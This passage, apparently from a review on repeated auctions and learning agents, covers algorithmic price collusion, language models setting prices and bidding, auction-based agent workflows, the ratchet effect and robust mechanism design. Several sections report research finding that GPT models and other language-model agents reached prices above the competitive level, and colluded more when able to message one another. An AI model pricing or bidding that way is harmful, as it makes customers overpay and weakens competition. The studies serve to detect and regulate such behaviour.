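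Feedback again had a large effect on how quickly prices became competitive. Two programs that could work out what every price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000. At one price change an hour, 600,000 rounds take about 68 years, so customers could overpay for decades before prices became competitive.

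The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose after stations adopted automated pricing. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in places with two competing firms rose when both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the programs weakened competition, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software simply helped a station choose better prices. But we cannot tell from margins alone whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had misjudged demand.

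### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Part of the dispute is over the term "algorithmic collusion." Fish and colleagues define it broadly to include high prices that learning programs produce without human design. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. Hartline explains that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so firms that reach the same prices without one are generally acting legally.

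A researcher can test what happens when one program competes by forcing it to cut its price for a round and watching the other. If the rival responds with a price war that makes the cut unprofitable, and both later return to the high price, the programs have learned something like a cartel's strategy. Calvano and colleagues' programs showed this pattern. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders could not carry out such a strategy because they had no memory of past bids, and their low bids resulted from outdated estimates.

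If prices are uncompetitive only because the programs haven't finished learning, longer runs and better feedback should both bring them closer to the competitive level. Better feedback did so for the Q-learning bidders, but more time did not. Their bids stayed low for 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped experimenting, so the low bids were not just a temporary stage before competition. If programs sustain collusion by punishing price cuts, better information about rivals may strengthen it by making those cuts easier to detect.

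The answer therefore affects the remedy. Publishing winning bids could correct outdated estimates in one market and help enforce high prices in another. Banning communication would not help in either case, because the programs learn about each other from prices and results. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that learning inevitably involves such implicit exchanges of information, and that regulators should not ban all of them. Regulators would then have to distinguish harmful coordination from ordinary adaptation.

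### When agents pay one another

Agents that can send each other money can cooperate more directly. Yoav Kolumbus, Joseph Halpern and Éva Tardos study this in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*. Before the auctions begin, each user chooses how much their agent will pay the others after each possible combination of bids. The agents then learn to bid, taking the payments into account.

Suppose two users value an item at 1 and 0.5 in a repeated second-price auction. The first user chooses these rules:

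- If my agent bids 1 and the other agent bids 0, my agent pays the other 0.01.
- If my agent bids anything other than 1, it pays the other a ruinously large sum.

The large payment commits the first agent to bidding 1. The second agent then has no profitable way to win and earns 0.01 by bidding 0, so it learns to do that. In the long run, the first user gains 0.99 per auction, the second gains 0.01, and the seller gets nothing.

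Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos prove that this works with any no-regret algorithm and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. The outcome is also close to an equilibrium among the users, because the first user already receives almost the whole value of the item, and the second would have to pay too much to persuade the first user's agent to bid less.

The seller also loses revenue in first-price auctions, but keeps some of it. With the same values, if the second user makes no payments, the first user does best by paying the second agent 0.25 whenever that agent bids zero. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and 0.25. The first user's average gain rises from 0.50 to about 0.56, and the second's from 0 to 0.25. In the equilibrium that describes these bids, the seller's revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Bids in simulations of 100,000 auctions closely matched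 the predictions.

In these results, unlike the others, users deliberately set up the payments. In an ordinary auction, the law would treat such a deal as collusion. The theorems assume that users know each other's values and can commit to their payment rules. They show that users have a reason to make such deals, but not that anyone has made them.

### Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model starts with knowledge of markets, price wars and auctions from its training text. Fish and colleagues tested whether this knowledge leads to competition or to high prices. They had two copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, each control one of the two firms in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, along with notes it had written to itself. The models could not exchange messages, and their instructions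 did not mention collusion.

The models reached prices above the competitive level within those 300 rounds, whereas researchers often run Q-learners for a million rounds. Small changes in the instructions had large effects on price. Two versions both asked for the highest long-run profit, but one included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. In 21 runs of each version, prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder and were higher with the warning, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price of 1.92.

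Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment. After a rival cut its price, the models tended to charge less in the next round, especially under the first set of instructions. This fits retaliation, but a program that simply followed its rival's prices would produce the same pattern.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the models' reasons. When the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, its next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so concern about price wars explains only part of the result.

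The problem persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and the average price was 1.79.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects a model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices. When the models instead saw summaries of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, two copies moved their prices towards the competitive level. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

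*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which language models selling in simulated markets colluded much more when they could message one another. Regulatory oversight reduced the effect. Few studies have observed such agents trading with each other in live markets.

### Language models that bid

Fish and colleagues also put two copies of GPT-4 into Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. After every round, the models were told the minimum bid that would have won, the same information that had restored competition among Q-learners. The models bid almost the item's full value when their instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. When the instructions instead stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, each model earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, leaving the seller with about 77%. The seller lost much less than with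 the Q-learners, and the experiment had only 12 runs for each set of instructions, but it shows that disclosing the minimum winning bid does not guarantee competition.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examined disclosure across ten recent models. One of its markets was a double auction, in which three buyers submit bids and three sellers submit asking prices at the same time. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

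Under partial disclosure, each model knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. Under full disclosure, it knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved:

| Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
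| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The losses came from both sides demanding too much. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 80, so any price in between would benefit both. If the seller asks 75 because it knows the buyer's value, and the buyer bids 45 because it knows the seller's cost, they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 40. With full disclosure, sellers asked for more in every model, and buyers offered less in all but one.

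The participants failed to cooperate even when both would have gained, which is almost the opposite of collusion. This happened in a single round, so incomplete learning from past auctions cannot be the cause.

More information helped in some other settings. When two agents exchanged goods, full disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1% to 85.6%, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with full disclosure than with partial disclosure, because good exchanges were harder to find and exact values were more useful. The markets were small and artificial, and the published margins of error do not cover variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

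### Auctions that organise work

Some researchers want to use auctions to divide a task among AI agents. In a sequential auction, an agent buys an unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. Whoever completes the task collects the reward. In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues proved that second-price auctions can lead self-interested agents to the best overall plan, assuming that the agents are myopic and that each has an exact copy. The copies ensure that the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays the full value of the task and the money flows back to the agents who did the earlier work.

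Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that this leaves the winning agent with no profit, and that no owner would copy an agent just to compete with it. In one of their simulations without the copies, agents could translate French into English directly for 50 cents, or through Spanish for 2 cents. When only one agent could perform each step, the buyer of the Spanish text had no competition and learned to bid almost nothing. The agent that had produced the text could not cover its costs and left. That removed a buyer from the previous step, and the market eventually collapsed.

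All the bidding methods worked with four similar but not identical agents at each step, but some failed with two. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) also finds that such markets perform well when competition is strong enough, as Gemp and colleagues report.

The way agents learned to bid affected accuracy even when the rules and language models stayed the same. In a market where agents using Gemini-3.5-flash-lite answered questions from news and other documents, the market answered 73.4% of questions correctly with mirror descent, a bidding method that raises an agent's bids after a loss and lowers them after a win. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, it answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same language model without a market. As competition increased, the smaller profits led PPO to discourage higher bids,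 so its agents bid too little.

Small neural networks chose the bids in these experiments, while the language models performed the tasks. In the second-price auctions, Gemp and colleagues required agents to bid what they thought the task was worth, so the results do not show whether language models would bid honestly. They left collusion for future work.

### What language models change

A language model can respond to an auction's rules before it has any results to learn from. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) explains the rules in words to three model bidders, then holds a single auction. A new Q-learner would bid almost blindly in such a test. This could help a designer, since a model that can apply Vickrey's argument can bid honestly without thousands of rounds of feedback. But a model can also predict from the start that a price war would be costly, so it doesn't need the long learning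 period that limits collusion among simpler programs.

Q-learners and language models are also updated differently. A Q-learner usually changes its behaviour gradually as it gathers results, and each firm's program learns separately. But many firms may rely on the same language model, which its provider can replace for all of them at once. Versions of a model can respond quite differently to the same rules. In the exchange of goods studied by Erdogan and colleagues, full disclosure increased total gains for Grok 4.3 and reduced them for Grok 4.7. If firms' agents switched from one version to the other overnight, the disclosure rule that had worked best could become the worse choice, even if the firms, values and instructions stayed the same.

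## Can the designer keep up by updating the rules?

A designer can update the rules when participants change their behaviour, but data gathered under the old rules may not predict behaviour under the new ones. If a seller recalculates the reserve price from last month's bids, for example, bidders may respond by bidding differently. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and it is now known as the Lucas critique. Forecasters were using estimates of how people had behaved under past policies to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy can change the relationships on which the forecast relies. For instance, a past link between inflation and unemployment may break down once a government tries to exploit it. The problem is worse in a repeated mechanism, because participants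 have a reason to distort their choices if they know those choices will shape the next set of rules.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose a seller offers one buyer an item in each of two periods. The buyer values each item at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0.5 otherwise, and cares equally about both periods. In a single period, the seller earns 0.6 on average by charging 1 and 0.5 by charging 0.5, so the best price is 1.

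Now let the seller choose the second price after seeing whether the buyer accepts the first. No first price $p$ above 0.5 can then sell to every high-value buyer. To see why, suppose one did:

1. Low-value buyers would refuse, because $p$ is more than the item is worth to them and the second price will not be below 0.5 either.
2. Accepting would therefore reveal a value of 1. The seller would charge 1 in the second period, and the buyer's total gain would be $1 - p$.
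3. Refusing would suggest a value of 0.5, so the seller would charge 0.5. A high-value buyer who had refused would then gain 0.5.
4. Since $1 - p$ is less than 0.5, high-value buyers would do better by refusing.

In equilibrium, at most a third of high-value buyers accept such a price, and the seller earns no more than 0.8 over the two periods. The seller earns more by starting just below 0.5, where everyone buys and the seller learns nothing, and then charging 1.

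| Seller's plan | Buyer | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 1, then 1 after a sale or 0.5 after a refusal | Myopic | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| The same | Patient | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charge 0.5, then 1 | Patient | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Commit to 1 in both periods | Patient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Soviet factory managers faced what economists call the ratchet effect. A good year raised the next year's target, which gave them a reason to hold back output.

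Commitment earns more than updating here because a patient buyer gains nothing by refusing a price that will not change. No two-period plan can earn more than 1.2. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) prove in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* that if the seller knows the distribution of values, no multi-round plan can earn more per round than the best one-round mechanism. If a two-period plan earned more than 1.2, a seller with only one item could toss a coin to decide which period's terms to apply and earn more than 0.6 on average, which is impossible because 0.6 is the most a one-round mechanism can earn.

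### Learning from a single patient buyer

A seller who does not know the distribution must learn it from buyers. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study this problem for online advertising, where many auctions have only one bidder, so the reserve price acts as a posted price.

An ordinary no-regret algorithm does badly here. A buyer who values each item at 0.5 can refuse every price above 0.01. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm settles near 0.01. Its guarantee still holds, because no fixed price would have earned more against those refusals, but the seller has lost almost all the revenue. Faster learning would only make the price fall sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

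Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a factor $\beta$ after each refusal. For a million rounds they would set $\beta = 1000/1001$, so that each refusal lowers the price by about 0.1%. Let $\gamma$ be the weight the buyer gives to the next round compared with the current one. A buyer with value $v$ stops refusing once one more price cut is not worth the delay, which happens when

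$$v - p \ge \gamma\,(v - \beta p)$$

For a buyer with a value of 0.5, this gives the following prices:

| Weight on the next round, $\gamma$ | Sum of the weights on all rounds | Price at which the buyer starts buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.496 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.455 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |

In the last row, the buyer weighs one more refusal against a fixed number of remaining rounds. A buyer who does not discount the future refuses about 7,600 times, less than 1% of the rounds, and then pays almost nothing in the rest.

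The sum of the weights is the buyer's effective horizon, $T_\gamma$. Amin and colleagues prove that strategic regret per round approaches zero for this algorithm if $T_\gamma$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. They argue that advertisers are less patient than sellers, because showing an advertisement for a film long after its release is almost worthless. But the horizon has to be very short, since 100 rounds is about half an hour for an advertiser who takes part in 5,000 auctions a day.

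A second algorithm handles buyers whose values change from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase it tries every price for a while and then charges the best one for the remaining rounds. Once the trial is over, the buyer's choices no longer affect future prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie. Lying during the trial means passing up good purchases, and the buyer loses more this way when the trial is longer. The seller therefore has to test prices for longer than it would need to if it only had to measure demand accurately.

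No algorithm can succeed against a buyer who does not discount. Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. Without discounting, $T_\gamma$ equals the number of rounds, so regret averages at least a twelfth of a unit per round, however long the series. The seller can still learn the distribution, for instance by posting random prices, because the buyer then does best by responding honestly. But if the seller used that knowledge against the same buyer, the buyer would have a reason to respond differently.

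### Learning when bidders compete

Competition between bidders makes it easier for the seller to learn from their bids. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's 2014 model, the seller does not know whether an item is a type that bidders value highly. They propose starting with a low reserve price and raising it permanently once any bid exceeds a threshold. A bidder gains little by bidding low if a rival is likely to cross the threshold anyway. In their numerical examples, this scheme earned up to 23% more than the best fixed reserve. It requires competition and two clearly different types of item, and truthful bidding is only approximately optimal for bidders.

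Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, examine bidders whose values are new in each auction and who care about their long-run average gain. If the seller keeps updating a shared reserve price, bidders have a reason to bid below their values. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and the seller calculates the reserve from their pooled past bids. If both are honest, the reserve is 0.5 and each gains 0.083 per auction on average. If one lowers every bid by 10%, the reserve falls to about 0.474 and that bidder's average gain rises to 0.088, even counting the auctions lost by bidding low.

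The remedy is to give each bidder a personal reserve based only on the other bidders' past bids. In the example, the bidder who shades would still face a reserve of 0.5, and their average gain would fall to 0.081.

Bidders could still try to influence their rivals' reserves. Suppose you bid 0.6 against a rival who bids 0.7 but has a personal reserve of 0.75. If the seller removes the rival and sells to you, you have a reason to overbid in earlier auctions to raise the rival's reserve. The 2021 mechanism therefore offers the item only to the highest bidder, and leaves it unsold if that bidder bids below their own reserve. Honest bidding is then an equilibrium, and average revenue approaches that of Myerson's auction, even though the seller starts without knowing the distribution. If the bidders' distributions differ somewhat, the loss grows only with the square of the difference. With just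 one bidder, the seller has no other bids to use and again faces the problem that Amin and colleagues studied.

In practice, sellers also reduce each bidder's influence by pooling data. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* proves that when a seller calculates a price from $N$ bids, the effect of changing a fixed number of them shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. But Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that pooling different kinds of advertising space can produce a poor reserve price for each. They also describe a large field experiment at Yahoo, where Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz significantly increased revenue by using auction theory to set reserve prices. To limit bidders' incentive to manipulate, Ostrovsky and Schwarz left out the highest bid in each auction when they estimated values.

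### How much manipulation can a learner tolerate?

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the designer's loss grows with the amount of manipulation. In their model, a leader sets an incentive rule and learns a follower's private type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower knows how the leader learns. A budget $C_T$ limits the expected total of the follower's squared deviations from the best myopic action over $T$ rounds. In the worst case, the leader's regret grows in proportion to

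$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}$$

Without manipulation, regret over a million rounds is therefore on the order of 14, ignoring constants. With a manipulation budget of 1,000, it is on the order of 1,000, and if the budget grows as fast as $T$, the loss per round does not shrink to zero. The leader can achieve this rate with a simple running average and does not need to know the budget.

No learning rule can do better, because if the leader can tell two similar types apart, a follower of one type may gain by acting like the other, and the leader will then learn the wrong type.

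A little manipulation can even help a leader whose learning rule is biased. In one example, the rule estimates the follower's type at 46.2% of its true value on average. A follower who wants a higher estimate raises it to 47.6%, which reduces the leader's regret. As manipulation increases, its harm to the leader eventually outweighs the benefit of the better estimate. The results apply to one game with quadratic costs, so the exact rate may not carry over to auctions.

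### Retraining until nothing changes

Machine learning has a general framework for rules that change the data on which they depend. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the current rule, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that people produce under it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the designer's loss when the data are $z$. Repeated retraining means choosing

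$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Each new rule is the best one for the data that people produced under the old rule. A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data people produce under it gives the same rule. A rule is performatively optimal if it minimises the expected loss after people have responded to it, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$.

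Retraining converges to a stable point if people do not respond too strongly to changes in the rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move when the rule moves by one unit. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the data, and let $\gamma$ now measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

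A stable point can still be a bad one. Suppose a platform decides what share $\theta$ of a page to give to a new type of advertisement. Its profit is $\theta z - \theta^2/2$, where $z$ is the price that advertisers offer. For a given $z$, the best share is $\theta = z$. But advertisers take more interest in the format when it has more space, and they offer $z = 0.8\theta$. The platform starts by giving it the whole page:

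| Updates so far | Share of the page | Price offered | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

Every update looks like an improvement. At a price of 0.80, reducing the share from 1 to 0.80 would raise profit from 0.30 to 0.32 if advertisers kept paying the same. But they respond by offering less, and repeated retraining moves the share towards zero, which is the only stable point and the least profitable choice. Here $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, so the condition for convergence holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example where methods for finding stable points converge to the worst one when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable point is close to the best one when people respond only weakly.

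Later methods mostly make retraining more likely to settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes a version that penalizes large jumps between updates. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) also uses data from earlier rounds, which makes retraining converge faster and in more cases. Neither change would help the platform in the example, which needs to find out how advertisers respond to different shares.

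The framework also assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the rule. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), this assumption is the main difference from models that derive behaviour from what participants want. A patient buyer may not respond smoothly. In the two-period example, when the seller takes every refusal as a sign of low value, all high-value buyers accept a first price just below 0.5 and refuse one just above it, a jump that no finite $\varepsilon$ covers.

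### When the data keep justifying the wrong rule

A seller who learns only from the mechanism's own data can also get stuck on the wrong rule. Feng and Liu's basic stability test is easy to pass because it requires only that some belief consistent with those data would justify the mechanism. If a buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], every posted price can be stable. Suppose the seller charges 0.3 and sees that 70% of buyers accept. The seller could believe that these buyers all value the item at exactly 0.3 and everyone else values it at almost nothing. Under that belief, 0.3 is the best price and earns 0.21 on average. The data never contradict the belief, although a price of 0.5 would earn 0.25.

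Such a price would fail the stricter test of robust stability. If the seller learns that only 1% of buyers have values between 0.30 and 0.31, the seller should raise the price to 0.31, because 69% would still buy and revenue would rise to 0.214. But small discoveries like this would not move the seller away from a price at a local peak of revenue, even if a very different price would earn more, so the seller may need large experiments to find the best price.

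Rules chosen for their worst-case performance can also fail Feng and Liu's test. Data from running such a rule may exclude the worst case that justified it, which gives the designer a reason to change it. But the theory identifies only where updating could stop, not how the designer gets there. It also assumes that the designer knows the participants' strategies. One interpretation is that each generation of buyers takes part only once, so no buyer has a reason to influence later prices.

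### What participants learn from fixed rules

Even if the rules never change, participants can learn from them. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, consider a designer who has private information about the market and uses the same mechanism repeatedly. In their example, demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which. A buyer's value is either 1/2 or 1, with a one-third chance of being 1 when demand is low and a two-thirds chance when demand is high.

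If the seller and buyer meet only once, the seller can take the buyer's entire surplus by giving the item away when demand is low and charging 3/2 when it is high. The buyer has to agree before learning whether demand is high or low. A buyer with value 1 thinks demand is high with probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1. A buyer with value 1/2 puts that probability at 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. The seller earns 3/4 on average.

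This scheme fails if the buyer keeps coming back while demand stays the same. After one purchase, the buyer knows the price. If it is zero, they keep taking the item for free, and if it is 3/2, they leave, so long-run revenue is zero. The seller's best option is to charge 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns 7/12 on average. The seller can no longer profit from hiding demand but still benefits from knowing it, since a single price for both situations would earn only 1/2.

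Doval and Smolin prove this more generally for cases where the designer's information does not affect what an outcome is worth to participants. If the mechanism must remain acceptable and truthful after participants have learned all they can from repeated use, the designer can do no better than reveal the information and use the best mechanism for each situation. They also examine rules that respond to past reports, for a single, infinitely patient participant. Such rules can punish someone who reports high values suspiciously rarely, but they do not help the designer hide information. If the designer can charge payments, these rules do not expand the set of achievable allocations.

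### Keeping reports honest while learning

In a second-price auction, a seller can experiment with reserve prices without giving myopic bidders a reason to lie. Many other mechanisms lack this protection. If one is based on a poor estimate, participants can have reason to report falsely, and their false reports can make the next estimate worse. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents the Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism (DRAM) for such cases.

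Their main example is paying people to label images when nobody knows the correct labels. The payment depends on whether two people give the same label. Suppose cats and tigers are equally common, each person is right 90% of the time, and a labeller must be paid at least 0.1 to make looking at an image worthwhile. Two honest labellers then agree with probability 0.82. If each receives 5/32 when they agree and loses 5/32 when they disagree, an honest labeller earns exactly 0.1 on average, and someone who guesses without looking earns nothing on average. No truthful scheme in which guessing earns nothing can cost less.

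However, this scheme has no margin for error. If the labellers are right only 80% of the time, they earn about 0.056 for honest work, which does not cover the cost of looking. A payment of plus or minus 1 would keep them honest at any accuracy above about 66%, but at 90% accuracy it costs 0.64 per label, more than six times as much as the original scheme.

DRAM starts with a generous margin and reduces it as the estimates improve:

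1. In a warm-up period, the designer buys correct labels from an expert and pays participants for matching them.
2. The designer uses these reports to estimate how often participants agree, and calculates payments that would keep them honest under every distribution close to the estimate.
3. The designer uses those payments for a period, then repeats the estimate with all the data so far. Each period is about twice as long as the previous one, and the range of distributions that the payments must cover shrinks each time.

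With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, honesty is an equilibrium for all $N$ participants in all $T$ rounds, and the total payment above the minimum grows no faster than

$$N\sqrt{T}\,\log\!\left(\frac{N \log T}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The square root arises because after $n$ rounds the estimate is off by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the extra payment per round is proportional to that error. Using the same payments for about $n$ more rounds therefore costs roughly $\sqrt{n}$ extra. Han and colleagues also prove that any method that keeps everyone honest with the same probability must, in the worst case, overpay by at least a constant times $N\sqrt{T\log(1/\epsilon)}$. Two populations can need different payments but be too similar to tell apart using the data, so the designer has to pay enough extra to cover both.

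The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: participants are myopic and care only about their expected payment, their skills and the mix of images stay the same, and each expects the others to be honest. The method also needs correct labels at the start, participants who are sufficiently more likely to be right than wrong, and some advance knowledge of how often each label occurs.

In 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds with three participants, no participant would have earned more by lying or guessing at any stage. The simulated participants always told the truth, so the simulation checks their incentives but not how real people would respond. The warm-up lasted roughly 100,000 rounds and cost 3 per correct label, or about 300,000, which is a third of the minimum total that the designer had to pay participants.

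Assuming that labellers are myopic rules out the ratchet effect by definition. A patient labeller who knew that today's reports would determine later payments might have a reason to distort those reports. Han and colleagues note that the safety margin can absorb occasional lies and small changes in skill. But the margin shrinks as data accumulate, so a change that was harmless early on could break the guarantee later, unless the designer widens the margin again and pays more.

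### Commitment or flexibility

Committing to a fixed price protects the seller from the ratchet effect but leaves the price outdated if the market changes. To compare these risks, suppose that in the two-period example every buyer's value has a 20% chance of falling to 0.5 before the second period, that all the values fall together, and that everyone can see when this happens.

| Seller's policy | First price | Second price | Total revenue |
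|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Free to reset | 0.6 | 0.5 after a refusal or a fall in values, otherwise 1 | 1.10 |
| Announced rule | 1 | 0.5 after a fall in values, otherwise 1 | 1.18 |

With no risk of a fall, the fixed price earned 1.2 and the flexible seller 1.1. The flexible seller does better once the chance of a fall exceeds one in six. But the announced rule beats both, because its second price depends on the market and not on what the buyer did, so the buyer can't lower that price by refusing the first one.

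The personal reserves in the 2021 auction use the same idea, since each bidder's reserve depends only on other people's bids. In Amin and colleagues' model, the seller also announces the pricing algorithm in advance, but there is only one buyer, so the seller can learn only from that buyer's own choices. The seller therefore needs the buyer to be impatient.

Sellers may find it hard to keep such promises. In the example, a buyer who refuses a price of 1 must have a value of 0.5, so the seller could always make a sale by breaking the commitment. Legal commitments can also be costly if the designer hasn't planned for the right events, as the Swiss government found when most bidders left before its 3G auction.

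An announced rule also fails to prevent manipulation if participants control the data it uses. For example, Ethereum's fee formula is public and automatic, but block producers control the block sizes it depends on.

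## Which guarantees survive adaptation?

Updating the rules can encourage manipulation, so a designer may prefer rules that need less updating because they rely on fewer assumptions. Some guarantees hold for a wide range of priors, and others for any participants who learn well enough. But the designer then usually gets only a fraction of the best possible result.

### Rules that ignore the prior

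The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would become more realistic only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about common knowledge, such as a prior that everyone shares. A separate Soviet tradition began in 1969. According to Novikov, its researchers described participants' unknown characteristics with a range of possible values, without assigning probabilities, and judged rules by the worst case in that range.

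Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris took up Wilson's call in 2005, in work now called robust mechanism design. They asked which outcomes a mechanism can produce whatever participants believe about one another. If each bidder knows their own value, a rule that keeps bidders honest under every belief must make honesty a dominant strategy. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. The possible beliefs include certainty about one set of values, so honesty must be the best reply to those exact values, whatever they are. The halving rule fails this test because a bidder with value 0.6 who is certain that the rival will report 0.2 should report just over 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.3.

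### One more bidder

A second-price auction without a reserve passes the test but earns less than Myerson's auction. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem limits the loss. With uniform values, posting the best price to one buyer earns 1/4, while a second-price auction with two bidders and no reserve earns 1/3. Hartline gives a proof due to René Kirkegaard:

1. Run the optimal auction for the original bidders. If the item remains unsold, give it to the extra bidder for free. This earns as much as the optimal auction and always sells.
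2. Among auctions that always sell, the best one picks the bidder with the highest virtual value. If all bidders share a prior under which virtual value rises with value, that is the bidder with the highest value, who also wins a second-price auction.
3. The second-price auction with the extra bidder therefore earns at least as much as the auction in step 1.

It follows that a second-price auction with $n$ bidders earns at least $1 - 1/n$ of what the optimal auction would earn from the same bidders. For two bidders that is only half, but the share does not depend on the scale of their values. The table compares it with keeping an old reserve of 1/2 when values are uniform between 0 and a changing ceiling:

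| Ceiling | Share of optimal revenue with reserve 1/2 | Share with no reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |

The theorem still assumes that bidders' values come from the same distribution and that virtual value rises with value. A population that splits into two groups can violate the second condition. Suppose again that three quarters of buyers have values uniform on [0,1] and the rest have values close to 3. Charging one buyer just under 3 earns 0.75 on average, while adding a second bidder and running a second-price auction earns only 0.56.

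With two bidders, some auctions guarantee slightly more than the second-price auction when virtual value rises with value. The best known guarantee is 52.5% of the optimum, and no auction can guarantee more than 55.6%. For a narrower class of distributions that includes the uniform, normal and exponential, the second-price auction has the best possible guarantee, 71.5%.

### What caution costs

Rules designed for the worst case can do badly in ordinary cases. Hartline compares three ways to price an item for a single buyer when the seller knows only that the value lies between 1 and some maximum. The last column below applies them to a buyer whose value happens to be uniform between 1 and 100:

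| Seller's aim | Pricing rule | Guarantee | Average revenue if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum revenue | Always charge 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Highest share of the best revenue | Random price from 1 to 100, with an 18% chance of 1 | 18% of the best | 9.0 |
| Smallest shortfall | Random price from 37 to 100 | At most 37 below the best | 20.2 |
| Best revenue with a known prior | Charge 50 | None if the prior is wrong | 25.3 |

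The first rule gives up 96% of the available revenue to protect against a market in which every buyer values the item at 1. The third earns much more here, but it earns nothing if all values fall below 37. Choosing a worst-case rule therefore still requires a judgement about which losses matter.

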